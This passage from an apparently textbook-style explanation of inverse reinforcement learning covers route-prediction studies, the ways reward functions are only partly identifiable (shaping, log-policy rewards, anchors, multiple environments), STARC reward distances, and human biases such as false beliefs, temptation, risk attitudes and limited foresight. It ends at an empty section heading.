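Ziebart and colleagues tested their Pittsburgh model on 25 taxi drivers, whose GPS devices logged over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the reward to a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

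| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Compared with guessing that drivers take the fastest road, the learned reward matches about 6 percentage points more of the distance and almost fully matches about 10 percentage points more of the routes. Both scores depend only on the route that each model ranks highest. A third score, the average log probability of the recorded paths, was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the Boltzmann formula, so maximum entropy made a typical path nearly three times as probable. This may not be a test on new data, because the paths are described as training paths in the paper's text but as withheld paths in the table's caption.

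In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) extended the model to include a separate weight for each road segment, the time of day and live traffic reports. The extended model matched 82.6% of the distance, against 72.5% for the fastest route. The researchers aimed to recommend routes, but tested predictions instead because they found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess. Accurate predictions can be poor recommendations, since the best predictor will recommend a poor route if every driver takes it out of habit.

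Google's 16 to 24% improvement in "route quality" is also an improvement in predicting which routes people take. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) models the road network with 200 million states and splits two weeks of trips by date into training and evaluation sets. Its main score is the share of recorded trips that exactly match the highest-reward route, which *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) calls the "route match rate". The baseline is predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

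For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers in nine test cities only, where matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. About half of the drivers' trips therefore still differ from the predicted route, though often only slightly.

Most of the gain came from giving the reward more parameters. In the nine test cities, the driving baseline matched 42.7% of trips. A weighted sum of features raised this to 45.5%, and adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment raised it to 50.3%. The choice of behavioural model made little difference. With the same large reward, maximum entropy matched 50.1% and the Boltzmann formula with optimal Q values matched 49.9%. The best result came from a hybrid, which assumes that people weigh up all paths for the next ten road segments and then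 follow the single best route. Held-out prediction accuracy therefore barely distinguishes between these accounts of how people choose.

A reward can also improve on one score and get worse on another. Replacing the weighted sum with one parameter per segment raised exact matches from 45.5% to 49.3%, but also raised the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, from 3.9 to 26.7. The reward with more parameters was better at picking out the likeliest route but much worse at assigning probabilities. A navigation app needs only the likeliest route, but estimating how strongly people dislike hills requires the probabilities.

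Some of the 360 million parameters in the worldwide reward clearly don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted reward for that segment is large and positive. This reward improves directions by correcting an error in the map. If somebody fixed the map without refitting the reward, the error would be corrected twice.

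The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom were presumably following its suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

### Rewards that more data cannot separate

Partial identifiability is the condition in which several reward functions fit even unlimited behaviour equally well. The cyclist's three routes give a small example. Suppose the app had recorded the cyclist before route C opened, and counted 547 trips on A and 122 on B. The log ratio of the counts gives one equation for two weights:

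2w_h − 3w_t = 1.5

Every pair of weights on this line fits perfectly. At one end, w_t = 0 and w_h = 0.75, and the cyclist doesn't care about time. Further along, w_t = 4 and w_h = 6.75, and the cyclist minds a hill less than two extra minutes of riding. On held-out trips along A and B, both pairs score exactly as well as the true weights of 0.5 and 1.5. When route C opens, the true weights give it 33% of the trips, while the pair with w_t = 0 gives it 28% and the pair with w_t = 4 gives it 74%.

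*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of ambiguity experimental and separates it from representational ambiguity, such as whether every reward has been multiplied by the same positive number. Observing people in other environments can reduce experimental ambiguity. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change how an optimal person behaves in any environment, so no experiment on such a person can detect it.

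### Moving reward from one leg of a trip to another

In problems with several steps, there is another ambiguity, known as potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999.

Suppose the cyclist can turn left from home towards a river path or right towards a hill road. The first leg takes 4 minutes either way. The second leg takes 6 minutes by the river path, or 5 minutes and one hill by the hill road. At the true weights, the two legs have rewards of −2 and −3 by the river path, and −2 and −4 by the hill road. With γ and β both at 1, the totals are −5 and −6, so the cyclist turns left with a probability of 73%.

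Now choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each place, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The return of a two-leg trip through an intermediate place m becomes

R₁ + γΦ(m) − Φ(home) + γ[R₂ + γΦ(work) − Φ(m)] = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²Φ(work) − Φ(home)

The potential of the intermediate place cancels, and the remaining terms are the same for every two-leg trip from home to work, so the cyclist's choice doesn't change. With a potential of 3 at the start of the river path and 0 everywhere else, the two river legs are worth +1 and −6. An observer who took these numbers literally would think the cyclist enjoys riding to the river and hates riding beside it.

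Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Shaping is often harmless for predicting the cyclist's behaviour, but it causes problems when an observer has to work out which part of the reward belongs to an action and which to the place it leads to.

### The logarithm of the policy

With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula with soft Q values can be rearranged into an expression for the logarithm of the policy:

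log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the true reward after shaping, with the value function as the potential. This is why the logarithm of the policy, used as a reward, reproduces the behaviour perfectly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives the whole set of rewards that fit:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

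Here v can be any function of the state, and setting it to zero makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. More data can't help, because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n of the reward's numbers free.

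For the cyclist, the logarithm of the policy is −0.31 for turning left and −1.31 for turning right. It is 0 on both second legs, where the cyclist has only one option. With these numbers as the reward, the cyclist turns left with probability 73%, the same as under the original policy.

The city then brings in a one-way system, so that the left turn leads to the hill and the right turn to the river. The real cyclist now turns right on 73% of days. The log-policy reward is still −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right and zero afterwards, so an observer using it predicts a left turn on 73% of days. The reward therefore fails the transfer test, even though it passes the held-out test perfectly.

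The log-policy reward fails because it includes the value of the river path in the reward for turning left. If the observer had credited that value to arriving at the river, the prediction would have been right. But in the original data the left turn always led to the river, so the observer could not tell the two rewards apart. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* connects this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting models. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of the old rules is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

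### What each behavioural model leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which rewards remain possible when the observer knows the policy and the behavioural model is correct.

For both Boltzmann-rational choice with ordinary optimal Q values and maximum causal entropy, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution covers any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that leaves their average the same. It also allows any reward for an outcome that never happens, such as reaching the hill by turning left before the one-way system. All the rewards that fit the policy rank every policy in the same order in the original environment, so any of them is safe to use for planning there.

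A perfectly optimal person's behaviour rules out far fewer rewards. For any value function, a reward fits the behaviour if the best actions attain that value exactly and the other actions fall short of it by any amount. The behaviour therefore shows which actions are best, but usually not how the others compare. If the cyclist always takes route C, for example, a hill may count as 1.1 extra minutes, which makes route B second best, or as 1.9, which makes route A second best. If roadworks then close route C, the cyclist will take B under the first reward and A under the second. A noisier cyclist would occasionally have taken A or B, and those choices would have shown which was second best.

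Even this result for optimal people assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and the cyclist always happens to take the same one, the observer may wrongly conclude that the other is worse.

The guarantees disappear in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three behavioural models, if the transition probabilities differ at all, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as possible in the new environment. They illustrate this with a slippery grid, which could be the workshop floor away from the walls. A person who steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally right and ahead, or diagonally right and behind, each a third of the time. Steps in the other directions slip in the same way.

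Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, a step to the right averages 1 under both rewards, a step to the left averages −1, and a step ahead or back averages 0. On a dry floor nobody slides diagonally, so a person following the second reward would go left.

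A change in the discount factor can cause a similar error. Suppose an observer fits the cyclist's reward with γ at 0.95 and a planner uses it with γ at 0.9. The potential of an intermediate place no longer cancels completely, leaving 0.05 times that potential. A potential of 100 at the start of the hill road would then add 5 to the hill route, more than enough to outweigh the river's advantage of about 1. A smaller change in γ would have the same effect if the potential were larger.

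These are worst cases because they allow the reward to be any function of the states and actions, including absurd ones like the second reward on the slippery floor. An observer who knows something about what people plausibly want can rule out many of these functions, but then the transfer depends on that knowledge as well as on the behaviour.

### Extra information that narrows the choice

One remedy is to use an anchor action, whose reward the observer already knows in every state, such as quitting in the study of serial fiction. Suppose the cyclist can take a bus to work from either junction, and the observer knows that this is worth −6 from both. If the cyclist takes the bus on 5% of arrivals at the river and 12% at the hill, the log ratios of riding to taking the bus are about 3 and 2. Adding these to −6 gives the true values of the rest of the ride, −3 from the river and −4 from the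 hill. With these values, the observer correctly predicts the effect of the one-way system.

When the anchor action doesn't end the trip, the same idea gives one linear equation per state:

V(s) = R(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

Here a₀ is the anchor. With γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution for V, and the rewards of all the other actions follow from it. But if the bus from the hill is really worth −5, then the hill ride is worth −3, and the observer's estimate is off by one unit. The observer can't detect this error from the record.

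Another remedy is to limit the reward to a few features. If the cyclist's reward depends only on minutes and hills, the log-policy reward is no longer a candidate, because it gives a six-minute ride no penalty. The choice between the river and the hill still gives only one equation, w_h − w_t = 1, but combining it with the earlier record of routes A and B gives w_t = 0.5 and w_h = 1.5, where the two lines cross. This works only if the features include everything that matters to the cyclist.

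That solution combines behaviour from two settings, an approach that can also work without features. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the river and hill example, the log ratio of left to right is 1 before the one-way system and −1 afterwards. Adding the two equations cancels the values of the second legs and shows that the turns are equally good. Subtracting them shows that the river ride is better than the hill ride by 1.

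Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. The formula for the fitting rewards must give the same reward in both environments, so

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

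where the sums run over s′. This gives one equation for each state and action, and 2|S| unknown values. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy, so the best an observer can hope for is one remaining degree of freedom. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. With more people in more environments, the matrix grows in the same pattern.

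Checking the condition with estimated transition probabilities can be misleading, because tiny errors in a matrix's entries can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case. The reward also has to stay the same across environments, and people have to know how the new environment works. For example, a cyclist who keeps turning left out of habit in the week after the one-way system starts will seem to like hills, even if they don't.

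Some rewards stay ambiguous however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes only according to its own past, such as the weather or, in many models, the stock market. The cyclist may hate rainy days, but no choice of route affects whether it rains, so an observer can learn that rain makes the hill worse compared with the river, but not how bad rain is in itself.

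This ambiguity doesn't affect route predictions, which suggests the more modest goal of finding a reward that leads to the right choices, even if it isn't the exact one. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two people's behaviour leads to an optimal policy in a given third environment, even if the reward is not identifiable. The remaining ambiguity must not affect choices in that environment. The unknown penalty for rain doesn't affect them as long as rain falls equally on every route, but it would if the city built a covered path.

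An experimenter who can choose the environments can do better still. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a small number of environments removes all experimental ambiguity if the experimenter can present any environment. When the options are limited, and with real traffic they are very limited, a simple greedy procedure for choosing the next environment yields close to the most information possible.

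### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In simulations, researchers know the true reward and can compare it directly with the recovered one. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to compare them, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by 100 can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a reward with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

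Skalse and Abate instead use STARC metrics (short for standardised reward comparison), which have three steps:

1. Remove the effects of shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to fix any reference policy π and replace each reward with the average over s′ of R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s).
2. Divide by the size of the result, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. In their standard version, it runs from 0 to 1.

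If the cyclist faces the same three routes every morning, the standard version is easy to compute by hand. For each reward function, we subtract the average of the three routes' rewards from each one and scale the results so that their squares add up to 1. We then take half the straight-line distance between the two lists. In the table below, the loss is how much worse the recommended route is than the cyclist's favourite, as a share of the gap between the best and worst routes.

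| Recovered weights (time, hills) | Recommended route | Loss to the cyclist | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | A | 0% | 0 |
| 2, 3.75 | C | 33% | 0.23 |
| 1, 1.5 | C | 33% | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0 | B | 100% | 0.98 |

The weights 2 and 3.75 fit the record of A and B perfectly, and the weights 1 and 1.5 have the same ratio as those that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reached for this cyclist. A planner using either pair would choose route C, but the distances differ because a STARC metric also reflects the choices that a planner might face later. With the weights 1 and 1.5, routes A and B tie, so if route C closed, the planner would have no reason to prefer the cyclist's favourite route to the worst one.

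Skalse and Abate prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that, up to constant factors, the distance gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. Any other metric with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. However, each distance holds only for one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. The two rewards for the slippery floor have a distance of 0 on that floor and 1 on the dry floor.

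### Comparing a reward with what people want

A demanding standard for preference matching requires the recovered reward to rank all gambles between whole trajectories as the person's reward does, including gambles that no policy could produce. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards agree in this sense exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. If the discount factor is right, an observer can therefore ignore those two ambiguities but has to resolve the rest.

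Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so a recovered reward has to be checked against other evidence, such as what the person says. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* asked its taxi drivers what influenced their routes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated accidents 4.50 on average and weather 3.62. The paper used these answers to decide which features to include, but did not report checking the fitted weights against them.

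They also showed 21 students who drove regularly in the city a map with seven routes between two familiar places, and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 changed their choice depending on the situation. The taxi model has a single set of weights for all 25 drivers. If the drivers differ as much as the students did, those weights may predict the group fairly well without describing what any one driver wants.

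## How real people depart from the Markov decision process model

The taxi drivers' weights could also be wrong because drivers may not choose the way the standard model assumes. It assumes that people know what their actions lead to, discount the future at a steady rate, judge gambles by their average reward, look all the way ahead and notice everything that matters. It also assumes that they already know what they like, and that only the present state affects what they do next. People who act to teach an onlooker depart from the model in another way. Boltzmann noise allows for mistakes, but mainly for slips between options of similar value. When a person's mistakes lean the same way every time, those mistakes end up in the fitted reward as if they were preferences.

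### False beliefs about what actions do

Suppose the cyclist once rode route B behind a bin lorry and has believed ever since that it takes 12 minutes, when it takes 7. The true weights are still 0.5 per minute and 1.5 per hill, with β at 1. The cyclist chooses by the believed times:

| Route | Actual minutes | Believed minutes | Hills | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 61.5% |
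| B | 7 | 12 | 2 | 1.1% |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 | 37.3% |

A machine that knows the actual times, and assumes that the cyclist knows them too, sets up the same equations as before:

log(61.5/37.3) ≈ 0.5 = w_h − 2w_t (A against C)

log(37.3/1.1) ≈ 3.5 = w_h − w_t (C against B)

The fitted weights are w_t = 3 and w_h = 6.5. They imply that the cyclist would ride about 2.2 extra minutes to avoid a hill, when the true figure is 3. Because these weights fit the record perfectly, testing them on held-out trips would not reveal the error. Suppose a new detour avoids one hill and takes 2.5 minutes longer. The machine predicts that the cyclist will take it on 27% of days and recommends against it. The cyclist, who knows how long the detour takes, would choose it on 56% of days.

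The machine also cannot find the false belief by analysing the same record more closely. If b is the time the cyclist believes B takes, the two equations reduce to (b − 6)w_t = 3. This fits a belief of 7 minutes with a time weight of 3, 9 minutes with a weight of 1, or 12 minutes with a weight of 0.5.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) get around this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by first watching people do tasks whose reward the observer already knows. For the cyclist, that could be a race in which only time counts, with 1 point lost per minute. If the cyclist picked C about 55 times as often as B, the log ratio would be 4, so they must believe that B takes 4 minutes longer than C. With b set to 12, the observer can recover the true weights from the commuting record.

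The general method replaces the real transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equation with the ones the person believes, then searches for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. A single known task is not enough to identify the beliefs, because a person who believed that every button led straight to the target might press any of them. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person only confuses the effects of real actions with one another.

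In one test of reward inference, a simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that the "left" button might move them down. Maximum causal entropy IRL could not learn the user's reward when it assumed that the user understood the controls, but it could when it used a learned estimate of the user's beliefs about them. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned estimate.

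Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. They crashed a lot, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they expected slower physics than the game's. An assistant used this inference to work out where the player meant each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the actual game. Reddy and colleagues found that players landed significantly more often with this help. The players' agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

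This is good evidence that the belief model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assisted craft flew 30% slower on average, which probably makes landing easier for anyone. Players who understood the physics but couldn't plan fast enough might have produced similar data. The study with people also tested only the assistance, so the evidence on inferring rewards comes from the simulated user.

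### Temptation and ignorance

Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses their preference between two dated rewards just because time passes, but real people do. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this, divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1 per day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

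Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this into Bayesian inference with an example about lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the store. The value of an action at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

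where U is the undiscounted reward. The two walkers differ in how they predict their own next action a′. Alice is "naive", and assumes that she will go on weighing things up as she does now. Beth is "sophisticated", and predicts what she will actually do when she gets there, with the delay reset to zero.

Suppose k is 1 per step and, before discounting, donuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 24. The café is six steps away. One branch of the donut store is three steps away in another direction, and a second is four steps along the route to the café. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 24/7, or about 3.4, and the nearer donuts have a value of 2.5, so Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the second branch, the donuts are worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 8, so she buys donuts instead. Beth foresees this and takes an eight-step route that avoids the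 second branch. On that route the café is worth 2.7 at the start, still slightly more than the nearer donuts.

An observer using this model can infer from Alice's walk alone that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. An observer who assumes steady discounting treats the walk as evidence that she prefers donuts.

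The same thing happens over several lunches. When a walker chose donuts twice and the café once, the model put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59. A model that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible. The walkers were fictional, so these judgments can't be checked against real preferences.

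The model also gives each walker beliefs, which may be false. Beth's detour leads past a noodle shop, and she might have been heading there without knowing it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks without telling them what the walkers knew, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation as explanations, both in the model's results and in people's answers. A single walk is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right.

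Ignoring temptation is a more serious mistake when modelling someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. The model may predict their next cigarette very well but wrongly infer that they want to smoke.

### Attitudes to risk

Earlier, the cyclist chose between a road that always takes 10 minutes and a railway crossing that takes 6 or 14 minutes with equal probability, and split the trips evenly because the average times are the same. A cautious cyclist might treat the crossing as if it always took 14 minutes, and use it on only 12% of days. An observer who assumes that people choose by average time would conclude that this cyclist dislikes crossing the railway as much as four extra minutes of riding. If the city then replaced the crossing with a bridge, so that this route also always took 10 minutes, the observer would still predict that the cyclist would use it on 12% of days,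 but the cyclist would use it on 50%.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) replaces the average with a coherent risk measure, one of a family of rules ranging from the plain average to the worst case. One such measure averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and gives the cautious cyclist's 14 minutes when α is 0.5.

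Every rule in the family is equivalent to considering a set of possible probabilities and planning for the worst of them. These rules also account for people's dislike of unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and also when black wins. No single estimate of the second urn's mix can explain both preferences.

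Ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car had a 30% chance each of holding steady, speeding up or slowing down, and otherwise changed lanes. Singh and colleagues fitted the set of probabilities and the cost weights to one minute of each person's driving, then predicted another minute. Compared with a model that used the average, theirs cut the error in following distance by 22% for a very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, but by less than 3% for a risk-neutral driver.

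The cautious driver's main cost weights were similar in both models, but another driver's differed greatly between them. Not falling too far behind got 23% of this driver's total weight in the averaging model and 64% in the risk-sensitive model. The averaging model therefore implies that the driver hardly minded hanging back, while the risk-sensitive model implies that they minded a lot but were unsure what the car in front would do.

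It is hard to say how much of this is caution. For the very cautious driver, the inferred probabilities that the leader would slow down ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not how likely each was, so this driver may have misjudged the odds. Telling drivers the odds would correct a misjudgement but might not make them less cautious.

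In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) draw on behavioural economics and test their method on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes. Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires the modeller to specify the risk measure in advance.

### Short and varying foresight

The Bellman equation includes all future rewards, but people often consider only the near ones. For example, the left road out of the cyclist's home might have a 3-minute leg followed by a 9-minute one, and the right road two 5-minute legs. A cyclist who looks only one leg ahead compares 3 minutes with 5 and turns left on 73% of days. An observer who assumes full foresight compares 12 minutes with 10, and can fit these choices only with a time weight of −0.5. This has the right size but the wrong sign, so the cyclist appears to enjoy long rides.

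Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people planning ahead tend to drop a sequence of moves from consideration once they reach a large loss in it, which the researchers call pruning. Their 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, planning two to eight moves at a time. Some moves led to a large loss, with a gain of 140 beyond it. The loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. The first group lost nothing by pruning and the third group lost the most, but all three pruned about equally.

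If a loss of 100 leads to a gain of 140, someone who stops thinking at the loss turns down a profit of 40. An observer who assumes that they looked to the end has to conclude that losing 100 feels to them like losing 240. Huys and colleagues considered this rival explanation because people are known to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The volunteers did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but allowing for this did not remove the evidence for pruning.

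People also look further ahead at some moments than at others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Keramati and colleagues in which a mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth. The same study linked time pressure to shallower planning. By contrast, the hybrid model for Google Maps uses a fixed planning depth of ten road segments.

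Kim's group adapted AIRL to let the depth vary by state. Their method learns one reward and several policies. For each policy, it adds up that reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after them. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each state. The data came from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of held-out decisions in which the person took the action to which the model gave the highest probability.

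| Model | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Using the same depth in every state gives about two thirds of the improvement over standard AIRL on the crossing task and about half on the highway task. Copying the behaviour directly still gives the best predictions, as expected when the environment has not changed.

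The effect on the reward was small. The new reward correlated with standard AIRL's at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly below the agreement between two training runs of the new method, about 0.80 and 0.87. Better assumptions about foresight therefore improved the predictions a lot without showing that the old reward was badly wrong, and nobody knows which reward is closer to what the participants wanted. Each round of training with the new method takes at least four times as much computation. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting the same people under time pressure.

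### Limited attention

A person can plan well and still go wrong because their picture of the situation leaves something out. In 2022 the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues proposed value-guided construal, an account of how people decide what to leave out. A construal is the set of objects a person includes when planning. Its value is the reward the resulting plan would earn in the real world, minus a penalty for each object included. Someone overtaking on a highway should include the car ahead and the car in the next lane, because a plan that ignores either could end in a crash. They can leave out a car parked at the roadside, since it makes no difference to the plan.

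*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds learned habits of attention to this. For example, a driver from North Dakota may notice ice by default, while one from southern California may tend to overlook it. In the paper's model, people choose construals by the Boltzmann formula, using the construal's value plus a bias for or against each kind of object. The observer infers these biases from the driving.

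The main test is a small grid of road with two patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, hitting a cone brings a penalty of 10, and hitting a parked car brings a penalty of 100 and ends the trip. Ice has no penalty, but the car slides to one side on it with probability 0.4. A driver who notices everything avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch but not the second, and one with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

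If an observer assumes that the driver saw the ice, driving onto it looks like a preference. Banerjee's team made the task easier for standard IRL by supplying the true reward, which left only the noise, the discount factor and a possible bonus for driving on ice between cones to fit. The data were 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias, who used two icy gaps about equally. A bonus for ice could not reproduce the behaviour of someone who hadn't taken the ice into account. The fitted policy mostly used the first gap, behaved more erratically than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

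These tests used only simulated drivers, whose attention worked exactly as the model assumes. A later test used recordings of real traffic from the self-driving car company Waymo, but a trained program still drove the car under study, and the recordings supplied only the other vehicles. The results show that the biases can be inferred from behaviour, at least if people work this way. Even then, some are hard to detect. In the grid, simulated drivers with a bias against noticing parked cars noticed them anyway, because the penalty for hitting one was so large. The method also takes the reward as known, so Banerjee and colleagues have yet to infer what a driver wants and what the driver overlooks at the same time.

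### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to films may watch a western, a musical and a documentary before finding out that they love thrillers. A recommender that treats these as informed choices will get their taste wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. The person learns from the reward of each choice, but the observer sees only the choices.

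How much an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. A "no-regret" learner's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify this learner's best option well enough by assuming it is the one they chose last, but no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much they prefer it. For example, two cyclists might both settle on the flatter route, though one hates hills and the other only slightly dislikes them.

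Another kind of learner comes to estimate the rewards accurately but keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula. Again, an observer can infer from the noise in its choices how the worse options rank. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple method that estimates the rewards from the frequencies of all choices so far.

Suppose the cyclist has just moved to the city and splits the first 300 trips evenly between the three routes to try them out. After that, they choose by their true weights. An observer using frequencies would infer that a hill is worth 3.8 minutes from the first 1,000 trips, and 3.1 minutes after 10,000 trips, close to the true 3. The effect of the early experiments fades slowly, and a recommender is most useful to people who are still experimenting.

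These results are theorems about idealised learners. The method for the noisy learner requires a known β, and both kinds of learner have a fixed taste that they gradually discover. People may also acquire a taste for thrillers by watching them, which the theorems do not cover.

### Habit and memory

*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* defines a habit as an action that the situation triggers after enough repetition, whatever the consequences. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) used a two-stage decision task to test whether a habit is a sequence of actions that a person starts as a unit. On their account, if the first action is habitual, the second is too. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* examines the conflict between carrying out a learned sequence and pursuing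 a goal when a person could do either.

Sequences like these break the Markov condition, because the next action depends on the previous one. Suppose the cyclist habitually turns right at a roundabout when coming from home and left at the same roundabout when coming from the gym. If the two trips are equally common, an observer who records the state only as "at the roundabout" sees the cyclist take each road half the time and concludes that the two roads are equally good.

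Past rewards can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, moving to one box was a good choice with two moves left, because it lost 20 but allowed a gain of 140 on the next move. With only one move left, it was a bad choice, because people lost 20 when they could have gained 20. They still moved there on about 40% of such trials. An observer who saw only those trials would think that people liked losing 20 almost as much as gaining 20.

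The standard fix is to include history in the state, but this greatly increases the number of states. On a workshop floor of 100 squares with four possible steps, remembering the last step gives 400 states, and remembering the last five gives about 100,000. Most five-step histories will occur rarely or never in the record, so the observer has little or no data on them. Once the previous action is part of the state, the reward can also depend on it. The observer then has to decide whether the cyclist turns right after leaving home out of habit or because they like it.

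### The case for the simple model

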